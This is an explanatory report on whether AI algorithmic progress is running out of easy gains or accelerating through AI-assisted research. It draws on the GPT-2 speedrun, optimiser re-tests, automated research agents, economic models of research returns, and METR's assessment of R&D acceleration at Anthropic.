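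Companies publish too little about how they train their most capable current models after pretraining to establish a yearly rate of improvement for those later stages. One estimate from 2025 found that, on some science and mathematics tests, the switch to early reasoning models was worth about a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses that all training-related improvements together come to about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

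## Direct tests of whether easy improvements remain

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show how hard the progress was to make. If easy improvements were running out, each new gain would tend to be smaller or take more work than the last. Published improvements would often disappear when compared with a well-tuned older method, and an automated search for improvements to heavily optimised training code would find very little. Researchers have looked for all these signs, mostly in small models, where an experiment takes minutes instead of months.

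### The GPT-2 speedrun

The best public evidence comes from a contest to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in the least time. Keller Jordan founded it after Karpathy's code trained one in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips in May 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* gives the rules and the early records. Contestants must use the same chips and the same stream of training text, and their model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text not used in training, but they can change almost everything else.

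| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's original code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate, rotary positional encoding |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimiser, Muon |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the network design |
| Early November 2024 | 8.2 minutes | Extra connections that skip layers |
| Late November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster software for attention |
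| January 2025 | 3.14 minutes | Less precise arithmetic in the last layer |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 minutes | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | Work by an AI-for-AI company |

The last three times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an April analysis by METR (2026), and a social media post by Wang (2026).

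Training time fell by an average of 14% per record up to the 19th record, in January 2025, and by only about 1.3% per record over the next 63. The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that easy improvements ran out in less than eight months. METR traced where the ideas came from and found that techniques copied directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work 3-fold, and ideas invented in the race 1.6-fold. The record of late November 2024, for example, cut the time by 30%, largely by switching to a newly released library. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records came from inventions.

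Since January 2025, the average gain per record has held steady, and the effort behind it seems to have as well. METR (July 2026) estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, compared with about $200 before the 19th record. Two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. They thought the remaining ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

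These figures are rough because they come from interviews about six records and a language model's estimates for the others. They also leave out background work. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that's about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two contributors reported.

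A period of little progress isn't good evidence that the ideas have run out, either. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by more than a fifth in three months.

Whether a 1% gain for $2,500 counts as easy depends on what it is worth. Doubling the training speed again would take about 70 such gains, or $175,000 of labour. That would be very cheap for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, provided each gain still cost $2,500 and the gains carried over to the company's own models.

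### The 700-fold fall since 2019

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Parker Whitfill, one of its authors, calculated almost the same figure, 707, for training on fixed hardware. The speedrun accounts for a 31-fold gain in under two years, which leaves about 23-fold for the previous five. GPT-2 training therefore improved much faster once people competed at it. They often used techniques that others had already published, and those gains required only the effort of applying them.

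Willison (2026) quotes a similar-looking figure from Karpathy, who estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. This measures something different because it includes cheaper computing. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that the price of a unit of computation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves perhaps a 60-fold fall from everything else. Karpathy also matched the largest GPT-2's performance on a set of 22 tests, rather than its loss.

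Gundlach's own estimate counts only arithmetic operations. With the training text held fixed, the operations needed fell by about 1.6-fold a year, or nearly 30-fold over the seven years. Including gains from better text and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. The 2.5-fold figure therefore fairly summarizes how much faster people can now train a GPT-2, but it is a poor estimate of how quickly they discovered new algorithms.

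The speedrun's rules also forbid switching to a different collection of training text, which is one of the most productive kinds of change. Karpathy keeps a separate list of the time needed to match GPT-2 with *nanochat*, his own training code. Between January and early March 2026, the time fell from 3.04 to 2.02 hours. Lower-precision arithmetic with a larger model, and then larger batches, each saved about 5%, while switching the training text saved 27%.

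### Which gains carry over

The speedrun's clearest contribution to large models is Muon, a method for calculating how to change a model's weights during training. The changes to one layer's weights form a grid of numbers that is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon evens out the strengths, so that 10, 1 and 0.1 all end up close to 1. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, which add less than 2% to the training time. In the speedrun, Muon reached the same loss with about a third less text. Developers have since used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, Chinese models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

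Jordan agrees that some of the other tricks probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the next-token scores. He tested the October 2024 code on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. Karpathy's code therefore cost about 2.5 times as much, while the small-model records from the same date were about 3.5 times as fast as his code. Some of the benefit may have disappeared in the larger model, although the two comparisons use different targets.

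Gundlach finds similar gains in the speedrun's medium-sized track, for models with about 350 million parameters, where most of the improvement came from adopting changes found in the small track. He sees no speedrun change that clearly becomes more valuable with scale, whereas the transformer did in his team's experiments. Some changes may work at only one model size, such as a learning-rate adjustment that happens to suit a small network.

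Some recent gains may not transfer even to a slightly longer training run. Loading the data a third of a second faster shortens an 80-second run by 0.4%, but would make no noticeable difference to a run that lasts three months.

### Re-testing published ideas

METR suggests that Muon could be one of the rare ideas whose benefit grows with model size. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford found evidence against this in a careful test of ten optimisers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but the new optimisers had often been tuned more carefully than AdamW.

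After Wen's team tuned all ten optimisers, the best, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. The team also showed how comparing against poorly tuned settings could produce the earlier claims. They doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate in the settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. A researcher who compared a new optimiser with the original settings could therefore report a twofold gain even if it was no better than AdamW.

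The study makes new optimisers look less promising, but it also shows that people had missed a large gain from a very ordinary setting. It doesn't settle how well Muon works at the frontier, because Wen's largest model was more than 800 times smaller than Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained with a version of Muon. Moonshot had earlier reported that Muon needs only about half as much compute as AdamW. It may not have tuned AdamW as well as Wen's team did, but it had a strong reason to check before committing so much money.

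Published changes to the network itself have done no better. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google put dozens of proposed transformer modifications into one codebase and trained them under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of the helpful ones were minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase the team used, which suggests that some of the original results depended on small software details. The team largely kept the baseline's training settings, so it may have underrated modifications that needed different ones.

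Two changes that passed Narang's test, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, are now common in language models. When Gundlach and colleagues measured them in a small network, each saved less than 20% of the compute. The literature therefore contains far fewer useful improvements than a reader would expect from its abstracts, and a claimed speedup is weak evidence of a real improvement unless someone has retuned the old method too.

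### Automated search

AI agents offer another way to check which improvements people have missed, because they can try far more small changes than a person would have patience for. Their gains depend heavily on how thoroughly people had already optimised the code.

| Search | What it could change | Earlier human work | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code task | Code that trains a small language model | Little; the starting code is slow | 3× in May 2025, 52× in April 2026 |
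| Karpathy's autoresearch, March 2026 | The code and settings of nanochat | Months of tuning, mostly by Karpathy | 11% less training time |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | The optimiser, schedules and settings in one track of the speedrun | Human record on that track | 2% fewer training steps |
| METR, July 2026 | The whole speedrun program | Nearly two years of records | 1 to 1.5% less training time |
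| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Tuning by Google's engineers | Routine 23% faster, 1% less training time |

Anthropic, which designed and ran the test and sells the model, estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make its code four times as fast. It doesn't estimate how long a person would need for a 52-fold speedup, which may be well within an expert's reach after a few weeks. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in eleven months shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work. But most of the speedup comes from improvements that a careful engineer would have made at the start, so it isn't evidence that many ideas remain undiscovered.

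Autoresearch is a better test because Karpathy had already worked on the code. His agent repeatedly edited the training program, trained a small model for five minutes, and kept the change if the loss improved. In about two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, on a model twice as deep as the one the agent had used. The problems it found included poorly chosen optimiser settings and a missing scaling factor in the attention layers. The gains came from tuning that Karpathy had neglected despite his years of experience. He called them real but didn't claim they were novel research.

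Agents had much less left to find in the speedrun. METR had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run on tokens and computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly as much as one or two human contributions. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which combined the same few settings. The race's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only 50 to 60% of the speedup.

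METR also calculated how much could be spent on an agent before a person would have achieved more for the same money. For Opus 4.8 this was $3,300, assuming people need $2,500 for each 1% gain. If people need only $1,000, the figure drops to $120. The agents ran their experiments inefficiently, and newer models may do better.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search. The company, which sells computing for AI training, let Codex and Claude Code run about 10,000 experiments on its idle chips. Claude Code reduced the record from 2,990 training steps, set by humans, to 2,930. This took about 14,000 chip-hours, which would have cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour, the price Karpathy quotes for an H100.

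By April 2026, AI systems had also shared credit with people for four official speedrun records. METR rated the AI contributions as fairly shallow, but recent human ones were often no deeper. In one case, a system called Station discovered that a setting had not been taking effect in the compiled program for months. In June, the AI-for-AI effort that Wang describes cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3% gain that is more than twice the recent average.

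AlphaEvolve came closest to producing new knowledge, though mostly outside model training. In this Google DeepMind system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions go into later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while applying a well-known 1969 method twice takes 49. Its speedup for Gemini was more ordinary engineering. It made one training routine 23% faster, which reduced total training time by only 1%, so the routine must have taken up roughly 5% of that time.

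Even a perfect version of that routine could save no more than the same 5%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar point about chip use. Software that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast, whereas some learning algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Agents get quick, reliable feedback when they optimize chip use, so they may use up the easy improvements there without showing that many remain in learning algorithms.

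### Simple ideas found late

Some researchers find the history of machine learning more encouraging than any of these experiments. If people in the field took years to notice simple, valuable ideas, they have probably overlooked others.

Removing duplicated text is a popular example of an easy improvement. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text that Google had released two years earlier. Removing duplicates let models reach the same accuracy in fewer training steps and made them recite memorised text about ten times less often. DeepMind also took about two years to correct OpenAI's 2020 advice on balancing model size against training data, and chain-of-thought prompting came about two years after GPT-3.

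In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a more recent example, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and two layers. It starts with a draft answer to a puzzle and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers, and repeatedly runs the same network to revise first the notes and then the answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reusing a network in a loop is an old idea, and many laboratories could have afforded the experiment.

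But it can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on. Each version trained on a single family of puzzles, with many altered copies of each example, and the ARC version also trained on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. Grok 4 had already scored about 67%, and two months later GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5%. ARC Prize studied an earlier model of this type and found that most of its performance came from repeated revision and training on altered puzzles, and little from its unusual network design. The result suggests that cheap methods for narrow tasks remain, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can make language models much cheaper.

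Late discoveries can also happen when few ideas are left. Suppose researchers started with 100 simple ideas to find. If they find 20% of the remaining ideas each year, they find about 3 in the tenth year and have about 11 left. If they find 5% a year, they also find about 3 in the tenth year, but have about 60 left. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know whether the yearly number had fallen from 20 or from 5, so a race that records every success is more informative than a few famous examples.

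*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also points out that "each idea can only be found once". A developer that has removed duplicate text and balanced its model size can't get those gains again. But the supply of easy improvements isn't fixed, because new methods bring their own. For example, nobody could tune reinforcement learning for long reasoning before language models could reason at length.

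The date of a discovery can also mislead. OpenAI had already removed duplicates from GPT-2's training text in 2019, so the idea wasn't new to everyone when the later paper appeared. Other ideas needed bigger computers. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy notes that in 1989 Yann LeCun would already have recognised the design and training method of AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012. Karpathy gives most of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and built the data and software. Chain-of-thought prompting also needed more computing power, because it does little for small models.

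People inside the leading companies may know more about which improvements remain, but they have reasons to give a biased account. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that he used to read academic papers and find rediscoveries of things OpenAI had found long before. He said there were still discoveries to make in reasoning, but no longer simple ones that he could explain in an interview. He also expected no fundamentally new concept by 2035 beyond transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning, although he expected models to handle more kinds of data. He helped to develop these concepts at OpenAI, so his prediction reflects well on his former employer.

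Sequoia, which has invested in OpenAI, suggests in its written summary of the interview that many obvious advances remain, but McGrew expected the next ones to be harder to find.

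## Whether research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

Even if McGrew is right that the next ideas will be harder to find, progress could continue at the same pace if companies increase their research effort fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. AI systems now supply part of that effort.

### The Jones model

Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

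yearly gain in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. R is research effort, and δ only sets the units. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the yearly gain. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

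growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, the same researchers can keep doubling efficiency at the same pace forever, but if β is 1, each doubling halves the growth rate they can achieve.

For growth to stay steady, R^λ and A^β have to rise at the same rate. This gives the returns to research:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort

The formula is convenient because nobody has to estimate either exponent separately.

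In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity, meaning the growth that a given amount of research produces. It fell almost everywhere they looked. By the 2010s, the chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

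But returns can be high even when research productivity falls. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, a return of about five doublings in transistors for each doubling of effort.

Estimates for software are lower. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns for computer chess at 0.83, with a range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI lists other estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

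### Returns above and below 1

Tadepalli takes research effort to be growing at 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, based on staff numbers at the leading companies since late 2022. (A log point is a unit of the natural logarithm, so 0.86 is ln 2.36.) Published rates of algorithmic progress then give very different returns:

| Efficiency gain per year | In log points | Returns to research | Time for ten doublings if AI does the research |
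|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.47 | about 2,000 years |
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 1.07 | about 8 years |
| 3× | 1.10 | 1.28 | under 6 years |

The last column assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that λ is 1, and that the first doubling takes a year. Doubling efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. With returns of 0.47, the extra researchers don't make up for the added difficulty, and each doubling takes about 2.2 times as long as the one before. With returns of 1.28, each doubling takes 14% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates without more chips or people.

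Whether returns are above or below 1 makes little difference over a few years. Returns of 0.95 would give ten doublings in about 12 years, compared with 8 years for returns of 1.07. The difference becomes enormous later, because with returns above 1 the doubling times shrink towards zero and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

Toby Ord questions that last step in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argues that growth can't become infinite unless the generation time, which is how long it takes to build a model and use it to build the next, rapidly approaches zero. Training a leading model takes months, so a company would have to learn to do it in days, then minutes. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which might be dramatic enough.

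The result also depends heavily on how researchers count effort. Including compute for experiments raises the growth of effort to about 1.15 log points a year, which lowers the middle figure in the table from 1.07 to 0.80. Using the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, only about 23% a year, would instead raise the returns above 4. The leading companies use many outside ideas, so their own headcount isn't obviously the right measure.

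### The 15% threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors ask how much a better model has to help AI research for self-improvement to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying a model's training compute by *e* (about 2.7) raises its score by about 6.5 points, so each point takes about 15% more compute or algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.

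One estimate puts the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. At that rate of return, making algorithms 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort. If a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive, that gain is enough to produce the next point, and progress sustains itself.

Cunningham's team estimates that the actual benefit is 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and the team spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A benefit of 15% a point over the same range would require a gain of around tenfold.

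Even fourfold is probably too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4- and 2-fold. Measured gains were smaller, at least until late 2025. In METR's first trial, open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2026). In a later trial, developers who had also taken part in the first were 18% faster, though the confidence interval includes no gain. METR thinks the real speed-up could be much larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were often missing from the later trial.

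Thomas Kwa of METR argues for a higher figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The threshold is as uncertain as the benefit. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 1.89 for the returns in language models. At that value, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a 9% benefit would exceed it. If the returns were 0.47, the threshold would be about 33%.

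Cunningham's team describes a second way to estimate the benefit, which gives a less explosive result. Older research suggests that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of a model. Extra copies help research only in proportion to their share of its total cost. For the benefit to reach 15% per point, at least half of all research spending would have to go to compute for running AI researchers. Companies don't publish that share, but it's rising quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

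### Tadepalli's two conditions

A single score treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI does per unit of compute, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. Progress sustains itself only if the returns for both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers is spread across more tasks.

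His efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns take more steps:

1. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year.
2. About 46% of this came from better software and the rest from more compute. With compute fixed, only the software part would continue.
3. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't do before. The human-only share therefore shrinks by about 1.16 log points a year.
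4. Research tasks can replace each other only partly, so a small human-only share can hold back a lot of automated work. Allowing for this multiplies the effect of shrinking it by about 2.6. Dividing by the growth of effort gives returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The third step is weak because it relies on just 15 tasks that take people longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks as short as one hour, the 60% falls to about 30%, which would lower the returns to about 1.4.

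He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their likely ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

The efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Half of the weight in this figure is given to an estimate based on the falling price of running open models. The returns would be 1.36 using that estimate alone and about 0.78 using only the other three. If Byrnes is right that prices fell mainly because of distillation from ever larger models, 0.78 is closer to what would happen with fixed compute.

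Cunningham's and Tadepalli's results answer different questions, so they need not conflict. Cunningham's team asks whether a better model currently adds enough to research. Tadepalli asks what would happen in the long run if horizons kept growing at their past rate and AI could do nearly all research tasks. The loop could easily be too weak today and strong enough later. Cunningham's team thinks the benefit of each extra point has been rising.

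Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. He counts superhuman research judgement only as extra efficiency, which may make an explosion look harder.

### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Manish Shetty proposed a simpler model in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026). In it, ideas are apples at different heights, and an AI system can pick only those below a certain height. More agents empty the lower branches sooner but still can't reach the higher ones. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

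Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and the current model can find 30 of them. Ten times as many agents might find those 30 in one week instead of ten, and then they would have nothing left to do. A better model that could find 40 would bring another short burst of progress. Whether these bursts add up to lasting acceleration depends on how much each set of improvements increases what the next model can find.

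The picture fits METR's speedrun experiment, in which agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. It also suggests that a sudden run of discoveries by a new AI system is weak evidence of how long the run will last. Tadepalli notes that the model assumes AI labour is abundant, so it can't show what happens when a company runs short of chips for its agents.

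### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run their AI assistants. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI gave a company ten times as many researchers but no more chips, many of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute, but if it is above 1, adding researchers can keep raising output with the same compute.

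The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute depends on how compute is measured. It is 2.58 when all research compute is counted. At that value, if researchers and chips matter equally, ten times as many researchers using the same chips would do about 4.6 times as much research. When compute is measured by how many experiments the size of a leading model it can run, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, ten times as many researchers using the same chips would do no more research.

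The answer depends mainly on whether small experiments are good enough. They were for much of the GPT-2 speedrun, but they would have understated the value of the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. AIs doing research might overcome this problem by designing better small experiments or looking for methods that don't need scale. Neither estimate can rule that out, because both come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

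### The ECI and the laboratories' own measures

Capabilities have been improving faster than they did a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The best public ECI score rose fairly steadily from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with about 14 in Epoch AI's longer trend.

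During this period, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold. At the slope Cunningham's team uses, growth in compute alone would add about 10 points a year. That leaves 4 to 6 points for better methods, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.9- to 2.6-fold a year. This is close to the rates from before AI did much research, so public scores show little sign of a strong feedback loop. But AI may already be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case growth in scores would have slowed without it.

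Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's model research Claude has taken over. It divides the research into 378 kinds of task, rates Claude's role in each, and weights each by the staff time it takes. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals. In September it said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

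The two findings are compatible. If Claude could do 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The index also leaves out Claude's help on tasks that people still lead.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Automated" overstates the agents' independence, because people still set the priorities and, according to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help.

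### Naam's case and the METR report

Naam (2026) made the most detailed sceptical argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI automates only short pieces of research, the speed-ups from better models are shrinking, faster progress takes exponentially more money and compute, and nobody had yet seen an acceleration.

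Naam's gap is much wider than the gap between 9% and 15%. The size of the productivity gain can explain most of the difference. With the 1.4- to 2-fold gain from METR's survey instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain, the benefit is only 2 to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

His last reason soon looked weaker. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and concluded, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to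 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Much of the evidence of acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. This helps explain why Naam, writing six weeks earlier, saw no acceleration.

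METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's twofold speed-up, which implies that without AI the pace would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model estimate their own productivity gain at about 12-fold, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so they don't establish that the gain clears the 15% threshold. A 12-fold gain for individuals is also hard to reconcile with the company's twofold speed-up.

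Infobae also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

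Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, by early November Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

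Some sceptics he cites reply that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out the compute used for experiments or for running AI researchers. The report is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up research at a company whose resources are growing quickly, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

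One fast year also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. In the Jones model, a one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress at first, but the speed-up fades as the remaining ideas get harder to find. Progress would stay faster only if each new AI model added enough further help to offset this. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also see faster progress, but they see each unit of it getting more expensive and think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

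Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress at AI research as it did at mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks persistently pursuing easy gains works well in both fields. The comparison works best for ideas that agents can test quickly. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, whereas some ideas about large models take weeks to test on thousands of chips.
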